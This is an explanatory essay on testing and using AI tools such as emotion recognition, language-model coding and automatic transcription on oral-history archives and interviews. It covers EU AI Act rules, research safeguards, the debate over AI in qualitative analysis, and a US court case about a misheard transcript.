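The European Union's AI Act treats inferences from the voice more strictly than inferences from text. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Under the Act, biometric data includes voices and faces but not written text. The Act's rules on emotion recognition can therefore cover software that infers reluctance from a recording, but not software that infers it from the transcript.

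Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' anger. An employer who interviewed current staff about a factory fire and ran the recordings through an emotion classifier would risk breaking the ban.

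Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings extra duties, and anyone who uses it must tell the people exposed to it, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*. The Act also lists polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police or migration authorities use them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a project needs to check which ones apply.

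The distinction between labelling and pointing has a rough parallel in the law. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that under the Commission's guidelines, observing that a job candidate "is smiling" doesn't trigger the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, but concluding that the candidate "is happy" does. By the same reasoning, "a four-second silence" is probably an observation and "reluctant" an inference. The Act's preamble also warns of the "limited reliability" of emotion recognition systems, as quoted in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025).

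### Changing the voice and keeping the words

A team can edit the sound of recordings to test whether its model uses the voice. The team chooses perhaps 50 short passages, makes several versions of each with the same words, and asks the model the same question about every version.

| Version | What the team changes | What to expect from a model that uses the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run twice | Nothing | Only chance differences |
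| Flat pitch | Holds the pitch constant and keeps the timing | Different answers about tone |
| New reading | Has someone say the same words in another tone | Answers that follow the new tone |
| Pause removed | Cuts a long pause to a fraction of a second | No report of the pause |
| Pause added | Inserts four seconds of the room's background noise | A report of the pause at the right time |

The two runs of the original show how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose the runs give different answers for 8 of the 50 passages. If flattening the pitch changes 9 answers, there is no sign that the model uses pitch, even if it confidently writes that the narrator "sounds anxious". If flattening changes 30, pitch clearly affects the answers, but the original answers may still be wrong. To check whether they are, the team needs people to listen to the same passages without seeing the model's answers.

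Replacing the whole recording with silence is a poor version of this test. In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), this cut a model's accuracy at recognising emotion from 84.3% to 17.2%, but it removed the words as well as the voice, so the drop doesn't show which one the model had relied on. If the model also receives a transcript, the words remain available, but a completely silent file may itself make the model behave oddly. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) repeated its tests with faint white noise for this reason.

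Small edits are safer. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) changes only the sound under chosen words. In the factory interview, the team would flatten only "It was shut", so that they could trace any change in the answer to those three words. They should also run the edited clips through a speech recogniser, and listen to a few, to check that the words are still clear.

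The model should receive one version at a time, as it would in real use. When Miller and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro both recordings and both replies together, it matched them correctly 91.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% with a single recording. The test should also use the project's actual prompt, because Banerjee and colleagues found that an internal change that greatly altered a model's free-form answers had no effect on its multiple-choice answers.

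The added pauses are the easiest part to score because the team knows where it put them. If the model reports 46 of the 50 at the right time and rarely reports pauses that aren't there, it can help the team decide where to listen. The team can't score the label "reluctant" this way, because editing the sound doesn't establish whether that label is correct.

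## Searching and comparing whole archives of testimony

Going back to the recordings is practical with forty interviews about a factory fire, but not with the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive, which holds about 55,000 testimonies in 40 languages, most of them from Holocaust survivors. The testimonies run to at least 120,000 hours, according to The Holocaust History Podcast's *Digital Humanities and the Holocaust with Todd Presner*, so watching them all at twelve hours a day would take nearly thirty years. Researchers have to search the archive or take a sample, and what they find depends on how someone described each recording.

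For a long time that description was mainly an index. Presner (2014), in *The Ethics of the Algorithm*, explains that its terms come from a fixed list and are attached to one-minute segments of video. They cover concrete things a survivor mentions, such as people, places and events, but leave out tone, doubt and silence. Such indexes often lack verbs too, so finding every mention of a camp is easier than finding every prisoner who refused an order. The factory narrator's minute about the back door might be indexed only under "fires" and "doors".

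Waitman Beorn, the historian who hosts the podcast, warns that a keyword search gives new users a "false sense of security". The list of results looks complete even if an indexer missed relevant material because they were tired or knew little about the subject.

### Two archives compared

Yale's Fortunoff archive, which began recording Holocaust survivors in 1979, has a reputation for letting them talk freely. The Shoah Foundation trained hundreds of interviewers to follow detailed guidelines, and scholars usually describe its interviews as more structured. Scholars based this contrast on the archives' policies, close study of selected testimonies and one small count. *The Shape of Testimony* (Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski, 2026) tested the contrast on 1,668 English-language testimonies, 1,000 from the Shoah Foundation and 668 from Yale.

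They divided each transcript into 15 equal parts so they could compare the opening of a short interview with that of a long one. They then measured "structuredness" in several ways.

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of topics | ChatGPT gave each question and answer a short title, then picked the commonest titles in each part | Childhood is the top topic in the Shoah Foundation's first three parts; at Yale, the ghetto replaces it in the second |
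| Length of answers | Word count | Yale's are longer early on and the Shoah Foundation's are longer for a while after the middle; the gap then shrinks |
| Interruptions | Share of the words that survivors speak without a break | Yale's survivors talk for longer at a stretch; interviewers in both archives step in less as time goes on |
| Type of question | A language model sorted questions into who, what, when, where, why, how and "other" | The Shoah Foundation has more "what", "who" and "when"; Yale has more "other" |

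"Structured" and "free-form" reasonably describe how interviews in the two archives tend to start, but they are poor labels for whole testimonies. Later on, the interviews become much more alike, and in both archives they move from life before the war through persecution and the camps to liberation and its aftermath. A clear difference near the end is the Shoah Foundation's practice of closing with family photographs.

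All of these measures use only the transcripts, which had no timestamps, so Trainin and colleagues used words in place of time. If a survivor stops for a minute and the interviewer waits, that minute isn't counted. Yale's interviewers were supposed to be supportive listeners above all, and much of what they did may have been silent, so the real difference between the archives could be larger than the measured one.

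The question types are the weakest measure. The study treats "other" as a sign of open-ended interviewing, but that category includes any question that is ambiguous or fits no other type. A closed question like "Did you have a sister?" could be labeled "other", while an open-ended one like "What was that like?" would probably be labeled "what". The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand but don't report how often the model was right.

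Some of the difference between the archives may also reflect the styles of a few Yale interviewers. Laurel Vlock took part in 136 of the 668 Yale interviews and the psychoanalyst Dori Laub in 108, while nobody conducted more than 22 of the Shoah Foundation's.

ChatGPT chose the word "resilience" for topic titles in the later parts of both archives. Lee and colleagues found a bias toward redemption in language models, so someone should read the passages before concluding that survivors talked about resilience.

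The method can't show rare events, even when it works perfectly, because it keeps only the three most common topics in each part. It would leave out the mother who cut her finger to wet her child's lips, as ChatGPT's summary did in Burzlaff's test. But a general pattern makes exceptions easier to spot. Beorn remembers a chart of when survivors reach each subject, and he was interested in the person who started with Auschwitz. From the chart he could tell which testimony to watch, but not why that person started there.

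### Positive, neutral or negative

Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding with Text Classification*, analyzed single sentences. They used 1,002 interviews from the online archive Densho about the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. One researcher picked 558 clear, complete sentences from 15 narrators. A specialist in the history, fluent in Japanese, labeled each sentence by topic and sentiment, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. Because they didn't label the sentences independently, the study has no agreement score to show how hard the task was for people.

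Three models then labelled the same sentences. On topics, GPT-4o had the best F1 score, 88.7%, with Llama 3.3 at 85.0% and Qwen 2.5 at 83.7%. On sentiment, all three scored between 82% and 83%. Labelling every sentence neutral would have been right 52% of the time. The wording and set-up of the prompt affected the scores far more than the choice of model did, and GPT-4o's topic score fell to 13.1% with the worst combination.

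The researchers chose Llama, with its best prompts, for the whole collection. They began with over 600,000 sentences and used another Llama model to discard irrelevant ones, leaving 92,191. They ran this filter three times for consistency, but repetition wouldn't reveal a sentence that the model wrongly discarded every time. The final labels were as follows.

| Topic | Sentences | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
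|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 22,048 | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| Life before removal | 22,482 | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| Life during incarceration | 30,043 | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Military service | 9,181 | 12% | 63% | 25% |
| Return after the war | 5,096 | 20% | 53% | 26% |
| Movements for peace and justice | 3,341 | 29% | 36% | 35% |

If the F1 score pools the three sentiments, it equals accuracy, and about one label in six is wrong, or nearly 16,000 sentences. The true number is probably higher, because the test sentences were unusually clear and the researchers picked the prompts that did best on them. The study also gives no separate scores for different narrators or for positive and negative sentences, so we can't tell whether the errors are spread evenly.

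The article's discussion shows how easy it is to find a reasonable-sounding explanation for such figures, even when the claim being explained contradicts the data. It states that negative sentences outnumber positive ones about life before removal, and attributes this to discrimination. It also finds military service relatively positive, and attributes that to pride. The table shows the opposite in both cases, and its figures add up.

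Even a correct label is hard to interpret. "Negative" might refer to the event, to what the narrator felt at the time, to what she feels now, or only to her words. Suppose the factory narrator says, "The foreman came to see me in hospital." The sentence looks neutral or even kind until she adds that he wanted to know what she remembered. Cherukuri and colleagues removed the interviewers' questions and labelled each sentence separately, so their models had little chance of detecting this change in meaning. They also note that Japanese American narrators may express emotion quietly or indirectly, which makes "neutral" an especially poor guide to what they felt.

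The table is therefore weak evidence about how people experienced the camps. It is more useful for choosing which passages to examine. A historian could start with the 3,325 sentences about incarceration that the model marked positive and use the recordings to check whether each one describes friendship, is ironic or was mislabelled.

### Descriptions that readers prefer

Most people use short catalogue descriptions to choose which interviews to open. In July 2024, fourteen students and recent graduates in library science compared human-written descriptions of 12 American LGBTQ+ oral histories with ones ChatGPT had written from the transcripts. Nobody told them that a machine had written half of the descriptions. They preferred ChatGPT's description in 51.2% of the 168 comparisons and the human-written one in 26.2%, and were undecided in most of the rest.

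They had sensible reasons. Some of the descriptions written by people were vague outlines, and one read like an advertisement. Another put a transgender narrator's former name first. ChatGPT's versions tended to have more detail and more words that a researcher might search for. One reader did suspect that a machine had written a description, because its last sentence was optimistic.

This is decent evidence that ChatGPT can improve on a neglected catalogue. But the readers had about an hour for all 12 interviews, or five minutes each, and were told to skim the transcripts and recordings. Readers can't notice that a description omits an episode they don't know about. If both descriptions left out an arrest, readers would still judge the more detailed one better, and a researcher looking for arrests would pass over the interview. A test for omissions would start from a list of episodes, as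 with summaries, and count how many each description would lead a researcher to.

### Presner's case for computation

Presner (2024) argues in *Ethics of the Algorithm* that computers can help people listen to testimony as well as reduce it to data. In *Listening after the end*, a favourable review, Burzlaff (2025) describes how Presner illustrates the danger of such reduction with Jacobus Lentz, whose identity-card system in the occupied Netherlands helped the Nazis deport over 100,000 Jews. Presner calls what the system produced "bare data", people reduced to the few facts an official needs. An archive's database also sorts people into fields, so he asks how its designers could avoid repeating that reduction.

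His answer is to add to the index instead of replacing it. One method breaks sentences into subject, verb and object, so that researchers can search for what people did and what others forced them to do. "We had to wear the yellow star" then counts as evidence of coercion as well as a mention of the star. Another project gathers more than 2,000 fragments about Mala Zimetbaum, a prisoner who helped others at Auschwitz and left no testimony of her own. Together they form a portrait that no single interview contains and that nobody would have assembled by watching testimonies one at a time. His team has also measured pitch and pauses to find passages worth listening to more closely.

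Presner says this kind of analysis must keep every fragment traceable to the person who said it. He also treats a pattern as a reason to return to the testimony because, as he told The Holocaust History Podcast, "the computer can't tell me what it means".

These conditions answer the complaint that computation is presented as settling what testimony means, but they don't fully answer the complaint that it takes fragments out of context. Beorn worries that good transcripts would let people lift a phrase without watching the moment it came from. He recalls the Shoah Foundation's staff telling him years ago that this was why they mostly didn't want transcripts. The portrait of Zimetbaum has the same weakness because it joins remarks from dozens of people who were answering different questions, which is close to what Samuel disliked in edited oral histories. Breaking up sentences can also remove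 a speaker's doubt, as summarising can.

In 2014 Presner suggested that the index include several competing lists of terms, and tags added by listeners, so that the archive would hold more than one reading of a testimony. But a search is easiest to trust when everyone uses the same term for the same thing. The practical compromise is probably to keep the standard index and store other people's tags separately, with the name of the person who added each one.

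In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi examine chatbots at the European Parliament's archives and Luxembourg's national library. The software searches an index of digitised documents and passes those most likely to be relevant to a language model, which writes an answer with references. The search can find related documents that share no keyword. Finn and Khosrowi object that the software mixes finding sources with interpreting them, and that users may forget about material the archive never digitised. For testimony, it would be safer for such a tool to return a list of passages and leave the answer to the researcher.

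### Searching for what is known to be there

**Rare episodes** are the best test of a search, because a tool that finds every deportation may still miss an event that only one witness describes. The team draws perhaps 50 interviews at random, and someone listens to each in full and writes down one episode that is unlikely to occur elsewhere. A colleague who hasn't heard the interviews then tries to find each episode from a plain description, such as "a mother uses her own blood to relieve her child's thirst". Episodes from published books or articles make a poor test, since they may have been in a language model's training data.

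The team records how many episodes appear in the first 20 results, or however many a researcher would look through. If the search finds 35 of the 50, it finds about 70% of such episodes overall, give or take 13 percentage points. The same test is worth running on the old index, a keyword search of the transcripts and any new AI tool, because they may miss different episodes.

Two searches can also give a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Suppose a team is looking for survivors who describe a locked exit. One search finds 30 and another finds 24, with 18 in both. The second search found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all cases, the 24 it found are 60% of 40. Together the searches found 36 different people, so they missed about four. This estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to miss passages that are whispered or badly transcribed.

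The team should report test results separately for each language and group, because a search that works better in one language creates a false difference, just as uneven transcription does. The test results also allow a rough correction. If a search finds some episode in 4% of Polish interviews but finds only 40% of the known Polish episodes, the best estimate of the true share is 10%. Ten test episodes per language would be too few, because the 40% would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The team should try each search in the original language as well as in English, and record what share of each group's interviews has a transcript, since a transcript search can't reach the others.

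Another quick check is to count index terms per thousand words. UCLA Digital Humanities' *Ethics of the Algorithm* charts a similar ratio for 70 interviews that the psychologist David Boder recorded with survivors. If one group's interviews have far fewer terms per thousand words than another's, that group's testimony will be harder to find, however good the search software is.

**A link to the recording** should accompany every result, including every sentence counted in a chart. The Shoah Foundation's index already locates passages to the minute. If a transcript has no timestamps, alignment software can add them by matching the words to the audio. The link should start early enough for the listener to hear the interviewer's question. A team can then play 50 random results and report how many were correct matches.

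## Setting rules for a research project

A research team has to decide whether to use a language model before it decides how to check one. Many researchers think language models will never be suitable for some kinds of analysis, however accurate they become.

### The case against using a model

The best-known argument for this view is *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a statement signed by 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries. Two of its five authors, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis, a popular way of finding themes in interviews.

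In reflexive analysis, the researcher's own background and assumptions are part of the method. A researcher whose father was a foreman may hear fairness in the factory narrator's withdrawn accusation, while one who once lost a job for complaining may hear fear. Both write down where their reading comes from, question it and return to the interview, without trying to remove their own influence. Two good analysts may therefore arrive at different themes, so agreement between them isn't a test of quality.

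Jowsey and colleagues conclude that a model has no place in any phase of reflexive analysis, even initial coding. They argue that a model predicts words without understanding them, that this kind of research should remain human, and that AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. Their statement describes the point about harm as "more concerned with ethical objections rather than a methodological concern" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026, who welcomes the statement). Jowsey and colleagues do accept the use of software for word-counting methods such as content analysis.

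De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, replies that researchers should judge a system by what it produces. In a separate experiment, Jowsey and others had given Microsoft Copilot whole sets of interviews and asked for a complete thematic analysis in one prompt. One set came from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them. Copilot produced themes only for the parents and invented seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli gave the same interviews to GPT-4o one at a time, with separate prompts for coding and for grouping the codes. GPT-4o produced themes for both groups, and De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample back to the data.

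De Paoli reran only one of the five sets and changed both the software and the procedure, so we can't tell which change mattered. Still, the rerun shows that a bad result from a single overloaded prompt is weak evidence about what a careful team could achieve.

The score of 21 out of 21 is less reassuring than it looks, because the model had shortened what the speaker said in four of the quotations. De Paoli prints a similar case, in which a practitioner mentioned childcare, then school holidays, then broke off and started again. The model's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", with no sign of a cut. In another example, the published study quotes a speaker who begins, "I feel on one hand they would need", but the model's quotation omits the hedge and begins, "They would need".

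Even perfect quotations wouldn't answer the main objection, because similarity to someone else's themes isn't enough to make a reflexive analysis good. De Paoli considers that objection metaphysical and prefers a question that an experiment can answer.

Other replies take a middle position. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend using AI to support reflexive work if the researcher keeps close control. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the critics' concerns but distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* points out that "generative AI" covers many models, some of which researchers can run and configure themselves.

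Goh (2026) argues in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* that a model can prompt reflexivity in researchers without being reflexive itself. In a study of 371 classroom transcripts, a model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI analysis, and one example can't show how often this happens. Still, the analysts did the rethinking themselves, which makes the example a better guide for reflexive researchers than the high agreement scores Goh also cites.

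Better models will answer some of the objections but not others:

| Objection | Would a better model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Models invent quotations or overlook a group of participants | Largely, and a better procedure may help with today's models |
| Models miss irony and unspoken meaning | Perhaps; a team can test this on its own interviews |
| Models don't understand what they read | Not by its output alone, because people disagree about what understanding is |
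| The researcher's own reading is part of the method | No |
| Analysts spend less time with the interviews | No; better output may make it more tempting to skip them |
| AI uses energy and relies on badly treated workers | Not through accuracy; this depends on how companies build and run it |

The argument about the researcher's own reading is the strongest. If a researcher promises readers her own long engagement with the interviews, using a model to do the coding replaces part of what she promised. This includes initial coding, when an analyst often gets to know the material. The argument is weaker against using a model to find a half-remembered passage, or to offer a rival reading after the researcher has written her own.

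### Matching the model to the task

Most projects mix several kinds of work, so a team can make this decision task by task. Pi and colleagues distinguish four levels of interpretation, which are useful here because each has its own standard of quality. The table uses their levels and standards, but the factory tasks and suggested uses are not theirs.

| Task | Level | What makes the result good | Reasonable use of a model |
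|---|---|---|---|
| List every statement about doors | Descriptive | It is faithful to the words | Draft the list for people to check |
| Sort the statements under agreed headings | Categorical | The headings are coherent and cover the material | Apply a list of codes that people wrote, with a hand-coded sample |
| Explain why survivors avoid naming the foreman | Interpretive | The evidence supports the inference, which holds up against other readings | Look for counterexamples once a person has written an explanation |
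| Read the interviews through a theory of workplace discipline | Theoretical | The theory suits the case and the analyst applies it carefully | Find passages only |

Pi and colleagues placed 300 items from the literature on this scale by hand and found that existing automated systems cluster at the lower levels, with few reliable attempts at interpretation or theory. Their findings date from January 2026, and newer models may do better. But the higher levels will remain harder to check, because nobody can look up the correct explanation for a silence in the transcript.

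They also grade claims by structure, from a static map of themes, through a timeline and a causal pathway, to a system with feedback. A model might correctly code LOCKED EXITS and INJURIES in the same twenty interviews. But to claim that the locked exits caused the injuries, the team would need evidence about who tried which door, and when.

### What each safeguard catches

**Keeping the recording** makes it possible to correct mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Columbia University Libraries' *Lost In Transcription* reports that the university's oral history office, founded in 1948, treated the bound transcript as the finished work and sometimes recorded over the tapes to save money. Where that happened, nobody can check a doubtful sentence against the recording. But more than seven hours of unedited audio survive from an interview with James Baldwin, so researchers can compare the audio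 with the edited transcript and the book.

**Consent that names machine processing** catches a problem that no accuracy test can find: a narrator who would have objected. "We may use your interview for research" doesn't tell her that a company's computers will process it. A clearer form might say:

> "We will turn the recording into text on our own computer. We would also like to send the text, without names, to a company's language model, which will mark passages about the fire. People will check some of its work. You can refuse this and still take part."

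The form should also explain how long the company keeps the text, whether it may train models on it, and what withdrawal can't undo. A team can delete a transcript, but it can't remove one person from a total already published. People's preferences can be quite specific. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson let Columbia release the audio of his interview but not the 124-page transcript.

Consent is harder to establish for older collections. De Paoli got the UK Data Archive's permission to use a model on the parents' interviews. But the original researchers collected those interviews in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so the archive's permission can't show what the parents would have wanted. If a project can't contact the narrators again, running a model on its own computers at least avoids sending the interviews to an outside company.

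**De-identification** limits the harm if a transcript leaks or a company keeps it. Removing names isn't always enough, because anyone who worked at the factory might recognise the woman whose foreman visited her in hospital. A voice can also identify someone, so it is safer to transcribe locally and remove the names before sending the text anywhere. Replacing each name with a role or a consistent false name preserves more meaning than "[redacted]", which can hide whether a narrator is talking about her husband or her nurse.

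**Storing the prompt, input and output for each passage** lets a reviewer find out where a strange result came from. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that does this in Google Sheets. Each row contains one passage or document. The tool sends each one to the model separately, writes the answer in the same row, and keeps a history of the prompts and models used.

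Lu and colleagues tried the tool on 23 interviews about how researchers look after and share data. Two runs of GPT-5.2 agreed perfectly on whether each of three subjects came up, and the totals were close to those in the original study. But the model counted far more individual mentions. It found 43 or 44 mentions of research ethics boards, for example, while the original study found 33 in 30 interviews. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the tool saved a quotation for each mention, so somebody could read the extra ones and decide whether they count.

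Perfect agreement between runs shows only consistency, and processing passages separately can cut a statement off from a qualification in the next line. Google stores the transcripts even if the model runs on the team's own computer, so the consent form has to cover this storage too.

A team may also want to store the model's explanations of its codes, but these don't record how the model chose the codes. *From bullshit to friction*, which agrees that models can't do genuine reflexive analysis, calls such self-explanations "unfaithful".

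**Required quotations** catch invented content if the checking software accepts only an unbroken match. De Paoli's childcare example would fail that test, but the quotation that begins after "I feel on one hand" would pass, so a person still needs to read the surrounding lines. Checking quotations also doesn't show what the model left out.

Comparing the model's analysis with people's before scaling up can also reveal what the model left out. The team should decide in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise, after weeks of preparation, almost any result may seem good enough.

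**Disclosure in print** lets outsiders judge the project's choices. "We used AI to assist with analysis" is too vague for that. A factory study could report that a named model version marked passages about exits in 400 transcripts, that two people independently coded 100 of them, and that the model missed withdrawn statements in six. It should also publish the prompt and say what the narrators agreed to.

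### Letting narrators check the result

These safeguards don't include asking narrators whether the account is right. Columbia's office did this from its early years, in a process it called "audit-editing". Narrators received their transcripts, corrected errors, changed claims they had misremembered and filled gaps. Thousands returned their transcripts, but hundreds never did, and the office couldn't tell whether those narrators approved. Some narrators asked the office to withhold their interviews because they sounded less eloquent on paper than they had hoped.

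Review can remove evidence along with errors, because some errors are evidence, such as the wrong date that so many workers in Terni gave for the killing. The best solution is to keep the original and record each correction separately, noting when it was made and the narrator's reason for it.

The folklorist Katherine Borland described a different kind of disagreement in "That's Not What I Said" (1991). Her grandmother, Beatrice Hanson, had told her about a day she spent at the races in 1944, and Borland interpreted the story as a woman's struggle for independence among men. Hanson read the essay and objected that this was Borland's interpretation and no longer her own story. After they discussed it, Borland concluded that researchers should talk to narrators about their interpretations before finishing the work, but that narrators shouldn't have a veto.

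Hanson was objecting to a reading by someone she could argue with. If a model writes the summary, a researcher has to take responsibility for it before a narrator sees it, so that she has somebody to answer her. The researcher can then ask specific questions:

- Is anything important to you missing?
- Does any sentence sound surer than you were?
- Do these words and actions belong to the right people?
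- Do you disagree with what we think the story means?

The factory narrator might correct the researchers by replying that she never said the door was locked. She might also say that "my second family" makes the reunions sound happier than they are, and the recording would confirm this. If she rejects the idea that she was afraid of the foreman, the researchers can keep their interpretation, but they should report her objection.

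A summary is quicker to review than a transcript, so more narrators may reply. But a fluent summary can influence what they remember, so it is better to ask them what it must include before showing it to them. Some won't want to read about the fire again, and others may prefer a phone call. If mostly confident, well-educated narrators send corrections, only their summaries will improve. The team should therefore record who replied, and agree with each narrator beforehand how to interpret a lack of reply.

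### What professional bodies ask for

The main professional rules for oral history are older than these tools. The Oral History Association's *OHA Core Principles* (2018) call for transparency and ongoing consent, and a project can reasonably apply both to its use of language models. The US National Park Service advises projects to give narrators time to correct transcripts and decide what becomes public. Both recommendations apply whether a person or a machine made the transcript.

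The programme for *AI in OH*, a 2024 Oral History Association symposium, offers more questions than rules. Mary Larson asks whether putting interviews into language models removes the context that oral historians have spent years adding through audio, video and websites. Jane Collings suggests keeping full-length life stories in a kind of vault, partly to protect them from AI. Historians' guidance is also incomplete, because the principles the American Historical Association (2025) approved cover teaching, while a separate committee deals with research and publication.

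In guidelines first issued in 2024, the European Commission asks researchers to disclose substantial use of generative AI and warns against giving other people's personal data to outside systems without consent. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to describe in their methods section any AI used for analysis, and doesn't accept chatbots as authors.

Health researchers often report interviews using a checklist called COREQ, and a team has published plans for a version covering language models. The current version can lead to odd answers. De Paoli, for example, entered "1 hybrid artificial system" for the number of coders. That answer discloses the use of AI, but a reader would also want to know how many people read the interviews.

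### A workshop with five stroke survivors

*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (Beck, Cucinella and colleagues, 2026) applied many of these safeguards. At a workshop in Madrid, five people who had had strokes each joined a group of clinicians, engineers and researchers to design a device for a task the patient found difficult, such as cycling or showering. The study investigated how the patients had influenced the designs.

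Whisper, running on a local computer, transcribed about 90 minutes of discussion per group. A Spanish-speaking researcher removed names from the transcripts before they went to a translation service and then to Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5.5. The researchers asked Copilot for the final design, the ten most important considerations behind it, and up to five considerations from the patient. Each consideration had to be at most five words long and come with a quotation. The researchers didn't ask Copilot to develop themes, and four people analysed the groups' written worksheets by hand.

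The researchers developed the prompt on one group's transcript. For two other groups, a researcher did the same task before seeing Copilot's answers. They judged the agreement between the two sets of answers "adequate for our purposes" and used Copilot alone for the remaining groups. They also checked that every quotation appeared in the transcripts, and they published the lists so readers can compare them.

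The lists overlap a good deal, but some of the differences concern feelings. The man who wanted to cycle again said that he no longer had the same confidence in his body, which the human list includes and Copilot's omits. In the cooking group, the human list includes the patient's remark about her hand, "I've given up on that", while Copilot's has "Grip is difficult". Her group designed a splint to help the hand grasp, and a designer would probably want to know that she had stopped trying to use that hand.

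The human lists aren't a perfect standard. Only one person analysed each group, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed, and the limit of five points forces everyone to leave something out. Two groups are too few to establish a pattern. But loss of confidence was one of the main things the researchers learned from the patients, so its absence from Copilot's list is more worrying than the general overlap suggests. The worksheets recorded it, so the study didn't depend on Copilot to find it.

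The quotation check could also miss mistakes about who was speaking. Among the patient's considerations in the showering group, Copilot listed "The left side doesn't exist; he has to think about that so much." The words match the transcript, but "he" suggests that somebody else was speaking about the patient or interpreting for him, which matters in a study of the patients' influence. Beck and colleagues cite a comparison in which models rarely invented quotations (1.2%), but the error rate rose to 12.4% when it included partial matches and facilitators' words attributed to participants.

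Matching quotations to a transcript can't expose words that Whisper transcribed incorrectly. A researcher checked the quality of the translation for only one group. The article reports that everyone gave written consent, but not whether the form mentioned a language model. It also doesn't report that the patients saw the lists of their own considerations. Reading each patient their five short points would have taken minutes, and the man in the cycling group could have said whether confidence belonged on his list.

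The three groups that nobody analysed by hand amount to about four and a half hours of talk, and a researcher had already gone through the transcripts to remove names. For a project this small, analysing all five groups by hand would have taken little more time, and it could have shown whether Copilot missed similar remarks in the other three.

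## Checking a machine transcript before a court relies on it

A research project can tolerate some transcription errors, but a court may have to rule on a single sentence. In *United States v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, that sentence was about a lawyer, and the transcription software got the first word wrong. eDiscovery Today, a site about electronic evidence, quotes the relevant parts of the June 2026 ruling.

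Police in the city of Taylor had arrested Smith, who now faces charges of sexually exploiting children and possessing child pornography. Two detectives interviewed him the next day. After a bathroom break they gave him a printed list of his Miranda rights, which include having a lawyer present during questioning, and had him initial each one. The government later gave the defence and the court an AI transcript of the interview, in which Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard him ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

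### Why the first word mattered

Once a suspect in custody asks for a lawyer, American police have to stop questioning him until he has one or restarts the conversation himself. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the request must be clear enough that a reasonable officer in the circumstances would understand the suspect to be asking for a lawyer. If the officer would think only that he *might* be asking, the questioning can go on. Davis, a sailor suspected of murder, had told investigators, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer," and the Court held that this wasn't a request.

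Under that test, "I need to have an attorney here" would probably have been clear enough, and Berg would have had to consider excluding what Smith said afterwards. "Do I need to have an attorney here?" is a request for advice. Berg denied the motion to suppress the evidence, finding that Smith never unambiguously requested a lawyer and had knowingly waived his rights. The motion also challenged a warrantless entry into Smith's home, so Smith wouldn't have won all of it even if "But" had been the correct word.

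The two versions differ only in the first word. In quick American speech, the *t* in "but I" sounds like a *d*, so the phrase sounds close to a hurried "do I", which may be why the software made the mistake. Listeners can also use pitch, which usually rises at the end of such questions. If Smith had left out "do" and asked, "I need to have an attorney here?", pitch would have been the only clue that he was asking a question, and a transcript without the question mark would have read as a request for a lawyer.

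Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, argues that the bigger mistake is in the law, because courts have made the right to a lawyer so hard to invoke that the software produced the better answer by accident. The transcript was wrong either way, but this criticism of *Davis* does bear on transcription. Four justices in *Davis* would have required officers to ask an unclear suspect what he meant. Under their rule, the detectives would have had to respond to Smith's question as well, so the misheard word would have mattered less.

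The error did no harm because nobody treated the transcript as the evidence. Berg noted that no court reporter had verified it and that the government had supplied it only to help people follow the audio. The error also favoured the defendant, so prosecutors had a reason to point it out. The opposite error, a request transcribed as a question, would hide a violation of the suspect's rights, and his lawyer would have to find it by listening to the audio.

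### What the Texas ruling allows

The Texas Supreme Court ruled on automatic transcripts on 4 December 2026, in a case about depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial. Patrick Hughey had sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination. His lawyer questioned Ms Redd, a Reddico representative, over Zoom. A company called Skribe transcribed the video using speech-to-text software and a human transcriptionist who wasn't a certified court reporter. Redd read the transcript, made some corrections and certified it as accurate.

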